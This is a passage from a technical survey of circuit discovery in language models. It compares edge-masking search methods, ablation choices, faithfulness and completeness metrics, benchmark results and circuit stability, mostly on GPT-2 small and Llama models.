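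Training therefore uses states that never occur in the final circuit. With mixed inputs, each path still receives a real input, but a blend of two activations, like a mean, may not correspond to any real input. Rounding the masks can also undo what training found. Suppose a node needs a total signal of at least 1, and two edges each supply 1 on x_r and 0 on x_c. Masks of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 1 on x_r, but a common threshold rounds both up, which keeps an unnecessary edge, or both down, which breaks the behaviour. The random draws discourage such solutions because they make the total vary from draw to draw.

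Blending has an advantage when two edges cancel. With masks z₁ and z₂ on the edges that carry x and −x, their combined contribution is

(z₁ − z₂)(x_r − x_c).

This is zero whenever the masks are equal, so training can lower both together without changing the output. ACDC cannot lower them together because it removes one edge completely before it tests the other.

### What learned masks have found

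Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect-object prompts from 30 templates. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges and kept roughly 1,100. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model and the search time in seconds.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
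| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

For comparison, choosing randomly between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning optimizes this divergence directly, but it also gave the best logit differences, measured on prompts it hadn't used in the search. With one template instead of 30, the methods' results were much closer.

The researchers also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges and is over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. They tested it on logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt included an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 processors.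 Both circuits had less than 0.04% of the model's edges but were still too large for the researchers to interpret fully.

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. Unlike Edge Pruning, DiscoGP rounds the masks to 0 or 1 before running the network and treats them as continuous only in the backward pass, so training never evaluates a blend. It replaces whatever it removes with zero.

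Its loss has three parts:

loss = L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse.

The first part is low when the circuit gives the full model's answer. The second is low when the rest of the network, with the circuit removed, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. This pushes the search to include in the circuit every component that could do the task. The third is low when few masks are on. On the indirect object task, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges. The circuit was right 100% of the time and the rest of the network 49.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

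Because training adjusts so many masks together, it might assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by scrambling a small model's weights so that it no longer performed the behaviour, then searching for circuits that reproduced the original model's output. A method that learned masks over nodes had some success at finding such circuits, especially when it replaced values with zeros, while ACDC was less prone to finding them. DiscoGP can switch individual weights on and off, which gives it far more options than a mask over nodes or edges, so this control matters even more for DiscoGP.

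### One mask for many inputs

All these methods return one list of edges for the whole dataset. Suppose edge A carries the answer on half the prompts and edge B carries it on the other half. The circuit has to contain both. It would also contain both if the model needed A and B together on every prompt, so the list doesn't distinguish the two cases. An intermediate mask value doesn't help, because 0.5 means the edge carries an even blend on every input, not that it matters on half of them.

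An edge that matters on only a few prompts can drop out of the list. If removing an edge raises the KL divergence by 2 on 1% of the prompts and has no effect elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.02, so ACDC with a threshold of 0.05 would delete the edge.

A combined list also doesn't show which edges belong to which kind of prompt, as in Rai and colleagues' mixture of addition and box problems. Of the 1,852 edges in the two CodeLlama circuits, for example, only 653 were in both. One way to avoid this is to compute a separate mask from each prompt.

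### When edges back each other up

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the same data with 12 different random starting points. The circuits were about equally sparse and equally faithful, but two circuits usually shared only 50 to 70% of the edges that either contained. This could happen if the model has several ways to get the same result and each search keeps only some of them.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analysed this by classifying how edges combine at a node. It distinguishes AND gates, which need every input, OR gates, which need only one, and additive gates, or ADDERs, in which each input contributes separately. The table shows the state of a node with two inputs, counting a signal from x_r as 1 and a signal from x_c as 0.

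| Gate | Noising one input (start with both at 1) | Denoising one input (start with both at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Additive | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising misses edges into OR gates and denoising misses edges into AND gates, but both reveal additive edges. Most circuit searches use noising, which works well when the aim is a small, faithful circuit, because such a circuit needs every edge into an AND gate but only one edge into each OR gate.

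A greedy search that uses noising finds only one of the two edges into an OR gate. It deletes the first edge because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer with a built-in OR gate. In ACDC, which edge survives depends on the order of the tests, and in Edge Pruning it depends on the starting values of the masks. EAP finds neither edge because of the flat derivative.

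Chen and colleagues propose searching with both kinds of intervention:

minimize D(G(x_r) ‖ C(x_r, x_c)) + D(G(x_c) ‖ C(x_c, x_r)).

The first term is the usual one. In the second, the circuit's edges carry values from x_c, all other edges carry values from x_r, and the output should match the full model's output on x_c. If the circuit contains only one edge of an OR gate, the other edge still carries the signal from x_r and switches the gate on. The output is then wrong, so the search has to include both edges.

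They tested this on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, searching for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on tasks involving indirect objects, date ranges and grammatical agreement. Removing a circuit found with both interventions damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found with noising alone, so the combined search had missed fewer alternatives. Faithfulness was about the same. The circuits also varied less between random starts. For circuits of 1,000 edges on indirect objects, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

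Researchers can also run the two searches separately to label the edges. Edges that only noising finds count as AND, edges that only denoising finds count as OR, and edges that both find count as additive. On the indirect-object task, the OR gates mostly connected heads with the same role, such as backups for one another, while the AND gates connected heads with different roles.

These labels aren't fully reliable. A greedy noising search keeps one edge of each OR gate, and denoising finds that edge too, so the rule labels it additive. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will also contain additive edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the rule will label them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges. They also note that other gates exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. Changing one input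 of an XOR gate always changes its state, so both searches find its edges and the rule again labels them additive.

### What a removed edge carries

A search needs a replacement value for every edge it removes, and researchers disagree about which to use. Yu and colleagues argue for zeros, saying that counterfactual values preserve too much of the original. On indirect-object prompts, an edge's original and counterfactual values had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When they replaced everything outside an ACDC circuit with zeros, the circuit's accuracy was 51.6%.

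That accuracy is a poor measure of what ACDC was meant to find. The search used counterfactual values, which preserve what the two prompts share, while zeros remove that too. The high similarity is also expected, since the two prompts differ only in a name, and the test concerns the small difference that remains. Using zeros tests instead whether the circuit can perform the task without any contribution from the rest of the network.

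Neither choice is always better in practice. Using zeros, Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers with known programs, as ACDC had done. On the documentation task, zeros made ACDC's results much worse. The threshold that had given 98 edges and a divergence of 0.67 now gave 177 edges and a divergence of 3.35.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses gradient descent to find the least-damaging constant and compares it with other replacements on single components of GPT-2 small. The table's middle column shows, for the median component, the damage from the learned constant as a share of the damage from each method. The last column shows how closely each method agrees with counterfactual values about which components matter most, where 1 is perfect agreement.

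| Replacement | Damage from the learned constant, as a share of this method's | Agreement with counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual value | 88.9% | 1 |
| Learned constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zeros therefore typically did about nine times as much damage as the best constant. The same pattern held for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, learned constants gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual values, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than values from random prompts.

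Part of this advantage comes from fitting. Although the constants can't indicate which name is right in a given prompt, they can supply information that helps on every prompt, such as a signal that a name comes next. A circuit tested with them can therefore leave out the components that normally supply that signal.

Learned constants also restrict the choice of search. The best constants depend on which edges are missing, so ACDC would have to relearn them for every edge it tests. A mask search can learn the constants and the mask together, and the paper introduces one for this purpose, called uniform gradient sampling. The method estimates the probability θ that each edge belongs in the circuit. It then draws a blend for that edge with probability θ(1 − θ) and otherwise uses 0 or 1. Blends therefore occur at most a quarter of the time, and become rare as θ approaches 0 or 1. With counterfactual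 values, this method found an indirect-object circuit of 385 edges, less than half as many as in the smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality.

### Searching over whole paths

All these searches return edges, so they can't separate two paths that share an edge. *Isolating Path Effects*, a method from 2025, instead measures the effect of one complete path from input to output. In the treeified graph, this means putting x_c in one slot and leaving x_r in all the others.

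GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths, so a search over paths must skip nearly all of them. One approach is to start at the output and extend a partial path backwards only if changing it has a large effect. But changing a partial path changes all the complete paths that end with it. If two of these have strong opposite effects that cancel, the partial path seems unimportant and the search never reaches them.

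### How hard the problem is

Better algorithms may not remove the need for shortcuts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a node. One version is to find a circuit, of at most a given number of neurons, that produces the network's output on a single input when all other neurons are removed. This is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem remains hard even when the network has only a few layers. Many versions are also hard to approximate, so no efficient method always finds a circuit whose size is within a fixed distance of the smallest.

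These results are for the worst case, and a trained network may be easier. But they mean that when a search returns 385 edges, we can't assume that is the minimum.

A weaker goal is feasible. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one known component whose removal would break it, even if other components are superfluous. To find one, a researcher can put the components in any order and consider the circuits made of the first one, the first two, and so on. The full set works and the empty set doesn't, so somewhere in the sequence adding one component turns a failing circuit into a working one. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 15 tests for 32,000 components. The resulting circuit may be thousands of components larger than necessary, but the researcher knows that it needs the last component added.

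## Measuring how well a circuit fits

After a search returns a circuit, the researcher has to measure how closely the patched network matches the full one. Most studies report the match as a single percentage, which depends on the baseline, how the researcher averages over inputs, and what replaces the rest of the network.

### Unexplained effect and proportion explained

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calculate their percentage from two averages over the pairs (x_r, x_c). As before, G is the full network, G_H is the patched network, and δ measures the difference between two outputs.

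average unexplained effect: AUE = average of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

average total effect: ATE = average of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

The total effect is what remains unexplained if no path matters, so that claim scores 0%. The claim that every path matters scores 100%.

One example is the claim "only a matters" about the AND network with two agreeing detectors. If δ is the absolute difference between two outputs, the AUE is 0.25, because the patched output is wrong on a quarter of the pairs. The ATE is 0.5, because two random inputs have different outputs half the time. The claim therefore explains 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 50% of the total effect.

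The score can also be negative. Suppose the output is x + f₀(x), with f₀(x) = −0.9x. The two terms nearly cancel, so replacing the whole input changes the output by only 0.1 × |x_r − x_c|. A circuit that keeps the direct path and replaces f₀ is off by 0.9 × |x_r − x_c|, nine times as much, so it scores −800%.

A weak baseline inflates the score. Suppose a model that chooses between two names has a loss of 0.1 on every prompt. If all its paths receive x_c, it confidently gives the wrong name and the loss rises to 10. Now take a circuit that always gives each name a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. Its unexplained effect is 0.59 and the total effect is 9.9, so it is scored as explaining 94% of a behaviour it can't perform. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using a uniform guess as the baseline in such cases, which would give this circuit a score of 0%.

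Chan and colleagues' scores for the parenthesis classifier also use a weak baseline, since they set 0% at the loss from shuffled labels. *Causal scrubbing* notes that a calibrated guess made with no information has a lower loss than this, so it would score above 0%. The paper's appendix treats the percentage as an aid for comparing hypotheses, not as a meaningful fraction.

### Gains that hide losses

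The unexplained effect compares the two networks on each input and then averages. Another common method averages each network's loss first and then compares the averages. Averaging first was an advantage with the balanced questions about bigger and smaller animals, but it also lets an improvement on one input cancel a worse result on another.

A hypothetical network adds four numbers. The first three are digits from 0 to 9, and the fourth is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network's answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. A researcher wrongly claims that the fourth number doesn't matter, and tests this by taking the first three numbers from x_r and the fourth from x_c.

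| Fourth number in x_r | Fourth number in x_c | Change in output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | +2 | 4 |

Each row occurs a quarter of the time, so the average error is still 2 and the false claim scores 100%. The swap in the third row happens to correct the network's mistake, which offsets the damage in the fourth. This can happen only if the network makes mistakes, so the risk is greater when a model performs its task poorly.

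Comparing the outputs input by input exposes the error. Half the time, the swap changes the output by 2, so the AUE is 1. The outputs for two random inputs differ by about 5.8 on average, so the claim explains about 83%. The score is still high because the fourth number contributes little to the total.

Researchers disagree about whether this comparison should be the standard. Supporters point out that two networks can have the same average loss but give very different outputs, so comparing each network with the labels discards most of the relevant information. Defenders of average loss reply that the average is often what they want to explain. For example, they may want to know why a model does well on its validation data so they can predict whether it will do well elsewhere. If some of the model's output is random interference between components, an input-by-input score penalizes every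 explanation that doesn't reproduce the interference. *Causal scrubbing* gives the extreme case of a randomly initialized model, whose outputs an explanation would have to reproduce even though the model does nothing interesting.

One objection to using average loss is that anything that changes the output is part of the computation. A rule that helps and hurts equally on one dataset may be decisive on another, and a researcher who can dismiss discrepancies as noise can defend almost any hypothesis. Average loss therefore suits claims about how well a model performs, but showing which function a circuit computes requires comparing its output with the model's on each input.

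### Sufficient but incomplete

A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the model's output when everything else is replaced. It is complete if it contains everything the model can use for the task. Suppose a network has five identical components that each output +1 or −1, and the network outputs the sign of their sum. All five output one value on x_c and the opposite value on x_r. If any three keep their x_c values and the other two are replaced with their x_r values, the sum keeps its sign, so there are ten sufficient circuits of three components. Each is incomplete because it omits two components that do the same job.

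Replacing the same component in both the circuit and the full network shows how the two differ. If one of the circuit's three components is replaced, the circuit loses the vote 2 to 3, while the full network still wins 4 to 1. Wang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that their 26-head circuit was incomplete.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether the remaining network does as badly as one with everything removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The result depends on the replacement values. If the five votes average zero over the dataset, the outcomes are as follows.

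| Components in the circuit | Circuit alone, rest from x_c | Circuit alone, rest at means | Circuit replaced from x_c | Circuit replaced by means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Right | Right | Wrong | No signal |

With replacement values from x_c, a circuit of three components gets a perfect score on both measures even though two are missing. Using means instead reveals the omission, because the two components outside the circuit can still decide the vote. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) likewise reports that mean ablation led to much more complete circuits than activation patching. However, its circuits were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, which were much harder to satisfy in the paper's early results.

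Replacing a component's output with its mean can also give misleading results. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally uses components M1 and M2, but relies on M3 if M2 is off. M2's mean output is zero, so replacing its output with the mean makes the model use M3, and M2 appears unimportant. Replacing M2's output with its output on another input doesn't activate M3, so the model's performance drops.

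The backup heads in GPT-2 small create the same difficulty. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching the Name Movers had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. They then held randomly chosen downstream components at their values on x_r, so these components could not compensate for the patch. The effect of the Name Movers rose to 1.16, while the backups' effect fell to 0.60.

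They also score a finished circuit by the damage its removal causes:

kill = (full model's score − score without the circuit) / (full model's score − score with every candidate component patched)

All the scores are averages over prompts. A large kill score can come from general-purpose components that many tasks need, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks and call the result "net". For example, if removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2 on three others, they count the −0.2 as zero. The average damage to the other tasks is then 0.3, and the net score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

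Keeping only a set of components and removing that set can give different rankings. In a test on Llama-3B, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept one set of attention heads at a time and replaced all the others with zeros. On several languages, a comparison set preserved more accuracy than any other set, including the proposed circuit. Yet removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads can do the same work as the comparison set, or that zeroing the rest had removed heads that interfered.

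### The average and the worst case

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* took its worst cases from the full distribution of errors for three published circuits. For each task, it combined 1,000 reference inputs with 1,000 counterfactual inputs, gave every edge outside the circuit its counterfactual value, and computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

The original studies paired inputs more narrowly. In their indirect-object prompts, for example, x_r and x_c mentioned the same place and object. The paper tested both arrangements, using a million pairs for each.

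| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect objects | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Python documentation | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Date ranges | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Date ranges | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

For the documentation task, the paper's text reports 9.97 as a number of standard deviations, but in its table 9.97 is the divergence, which is 9.19 standard deviations above the mean.

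Mixing the pairs raised the average for indirect objects almost ninefold. The paper treats these pairs as fair because the place and the object have no role in the explanation of the circuit. If the pairs are fair, parts outside the circuit respond to both the place and the object. The mixed values may also disturb the network in ways that no single prompt would.

The worst mixed pair for indirect objects has the reference prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction is "them". In the highest percentiles, the circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and the paper suggests that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. The dataset contains only eight objects, so other objects may cause worse failures.

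The counterfactual input causes some of these failures. Five of the ten worst mixed pairs use the same replacement prompt, about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. On the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs share a replacement whose arguments include "file", and in most of them the circuit predicts "file" even though the reference input doesn't contain it. The date-range circuit's worst cases combine a late starting year such as 1694, which leaves only 95 to 99 as valid answers, with a replacement ending in 01, which allows almost any number.

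A sample can bound a high percentile of a distribution, though not its maximum. The sample's 99.5th percentile can serve as an upper bound on the distribution's 99th percentile. It is too low only if at least 99.5% of the samples fall below the true 99th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 1,049 independent pairs, the bound is valid with 95% probability. The million pairs in the mixed test are not independent, because they reuse the same 1,000 inputs on each side.

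### Testing circuits statistically

A raw score doesn't show whether a circuit is better than chance or as good as a circuit should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs. They allowed the share to be between 40% and 60%.
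- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining network's score on an input should carry no information about the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that was added at random. To measure the random effect, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change, up to 10,000 times.

They applied the tests to six circuits, including two in transformers that researchers had built to run known programs.

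| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Date ranges | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, but not by how much. A circuit that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half therefore passes, even though one that is slightly worse on every input fails. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass these tests.

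Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and date ranges were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size has probably lost some essential edges, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The published circuits also contained surplus edges. Removing about half the edges from the date-range circuit, or about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, barely changed its faithfulness.

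In the removal tests on these same two circuits, replacing only the circuit's values with counterfactual ones did more damage than replacing the entire model's. One likely reason is that replacing everything produces an ordinary run on x_c, while replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of original and counterfactual values that can do worse. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, and they concluded that removal alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

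### A shared benchmark

Researchers had difficulty comparing search methods because each study used its own tasks and scores. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardized the tasks, counterfactual inputs and metrics. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The track includes a model for a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on that task.

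With m as the average logit difference between the answers to x_r and x_c, the benchmark defines

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)).

It measures this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 50% of the edges and summarizes the resulting curve with two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. A circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers can have a larger logit difference than the full model, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CPR for finding components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task.

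The shared task brought in eight new methods from three teams. The table shows selected results for indirect objects on private test data.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| EAP with means | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
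| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The two scores in a row can describe different circuits, because a researcher can build one set of circuits from the edges with the most positive effects and another from the edges with the largest effects of either sign. A single curve can't both stay close to 1 and have an area of 1.85.

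Averaging the scores of several methods generally gave the best CPR. Recomputing edge scores on resampled data and discarding edges whose effect changed sign often gave the lowest CMD. Scoring whole paths worked well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen-2.5. Several methods are now so close to zero on the indirect-object task that CMD barely separates them. There is more room for improvement on the harder science questions, where Llama-3.1-8B's circuits had a CMD of 0.18 with EAP, 0.22 with EAP-IG and 0.74 with random scores.

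The leaderboard remains open, and later work has questioned its metrics. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, which gives little weight to small circuits. If one method reaches full performance with 1% of the components and another needs 10%, their areas under the curve are 0.99 and 0.90. On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, the areas are 0.67 and 0.33. The circuit recognition score introduced in *Slaying the Hydra* therefore uses a logarithmic scale. It can summarize faithfulness, kill or net.

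In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported results for JuntaLearner, which scores sets of components together and gradually shrinks the sets. On the benchmark's public test data, a single untuned run beat the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, a recent competitor, on kill, net and CMD. In GPT-2 small, Matryoshka Attribution's indirect-object circuits scored substantially higher than the full model, which would have raised their CPR.

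### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers who use the same metric must still decide how to remove the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher has to make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLPs, separate head inputs, neurons, learned features |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges, whole paths |
| Replacement value | Another input, zero, mean, noise |
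| Token positions | All, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Remove the signal from x_r, or restore it |
| What to intervene on | The circuit, or everything else |

These options give 384 combinations, though some make little sense. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different combination. They found that seemingly minor changes often led to significantly different scores for the same circuit, and they argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

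The indirect-object circuit, for example, is explained in terms of edges between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing whole heads. A head inside the circuit could therefore send its output along every edge, including those the explanation leaves out. Replacing individual edges instead blocks those routes and makes the test stricter.

The direction of patching matters for a similar reason. A researcher can run the model on x_r and replace everything outside the circuit, or run it on x_c and restore the circuit's components. Both methods should reproduce the answer to x_r. But if the researcher restores whole components, their outputs also reach parts outside the circuit, which can then help produce the answer.

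The replacement values used during the search also affect the final score. All the benchmark results above come from tests with counterfactual values. On GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when the search also used counterfactual values, 0.29 when it used means, and 0.30 when it used the least-damaging constants.

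## Checking whether a circuit holds on other inputs

A good score shows only that one circuit fits one model on one set of prompts. The search might return a different circuit from another sample, and the original circuit might stop working if the wording, the counterfactual inputs or the vocabulary changed. Researchers can repeat the search on new inputs and compare the edges, or keep the circuit and test it on the new inputs, but these two checks often give different results.

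Most studies compare edges with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The index falls quickly as the overlap shrinks. Two circuits of 100 edges each score 80/120 = 0.67 if they share 80 edges and 50/150 = 0.33 if they share 50.

### New samples of the same prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. They first measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, because a search averages that effect over a sample of prompts and keeps the edges with large averages. When they patched every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt, without approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates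 these effects, varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts is typically off by about 10%, which is accurate enough to recognize the strongest edges. But the search also uses a cutoff, and edges near it can fall on either side in each new sample.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated EAP-IG searches on 100 bootstrap samples, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. In a bootstrap sample, prompts are drawn from the dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits.

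| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date ranges | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Date ranges | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
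| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The paper's averages are 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, but the paraphrase average excludes the agreement task. Over the five rows with all three values, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than writing new ones. Part of the reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. But the bootstrap circuits were also much worse at matching the full model. On indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with it on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The conditions may therefore differ in more than the sampling, so the bootstrap column should not be read as a measure of sampling noise alone.

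Some of these circuits are also very small. In one comparison on the indirect-object task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges. In a six-edge circuit, replacing one edge lowers the index to 5/7, or about 0.71.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight rows, GPT-2 small on agreement, meets this criterion.

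Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average derivative over several steps between x_c and x_r. But the value may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a method called CEAP, which multiplies each derivative by the change in its own step:

score = Σₖ (∂M/∂a at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

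Here M is the metric and a is one component of the edge's value. An edge's score is the sum over all its components.

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two branches, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves from x_c to x_r. Edge 1 carries α², and its branch squares that value. Edge 2 carries α, and its branch multiplies that value by 0.8. Patching edge 1 would change the network's output by 1, and patching edge 2 would change it by 0.8. With many small steps, the scores are as follows.

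| Edge | Effect of patching | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG ranks the edges in the wrong order. The paper proves that CEAP never does this when the output is a sum of separate branches. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, such as the inputs to an AND gate.

To test CEAP, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000 per task and compared the resulting circuits. They tested two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on tasks involving indirect objects, date ranges and agreement. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

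### Rephrased prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and compared them across templates. The templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, while circuits from different groups shared almost none.

The high overlap for paraphrases in the previous table doesn't necessarily contradict this. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased only the date and indirect-object prompts, whereas the two disjoint groups appeared on the agreement task. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts.

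The agreement templates differ both in wording and in which noun the verb agrees with. After "The author from the towns", the verb agrees with the first noun, but after "The books that the author", it agrees with the last. In the second template, x_r and x_c differ only in the final word, so the relevant information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the first template, attention heads have to move it there from an earlier position. This could explain some of the difference between the circuits, and that part would be a real difference in mechanism.

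Such differences matter when controlling a model through a circuit. In one case, a circuit encouraged plural verbs on one prompt, but when the researchers patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs.

They also tested whether training a model with few nonzero weights leads it to use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models. But for one of the two coding tasks, overlap with circuits for other tasks rose to about the same level as overlap between templates. The overlap between templates may have increased only because sparser models had fewer components available, so the increase doesn't show that the model had merged its methods for the task.

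The abstract on the conference's website says it is impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, and the full paper's conclusion suggests the same. The abstract in the full paper says only that this "may be challenging". The evidence supports the weaker claim, because the paper mostly compares which edges a search selects, and two circuits with different edges may still work on each other's prompts.

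### One circuit on different prompts

A circuit that fits well on average can have terrible scores on individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures unfaithfulness as

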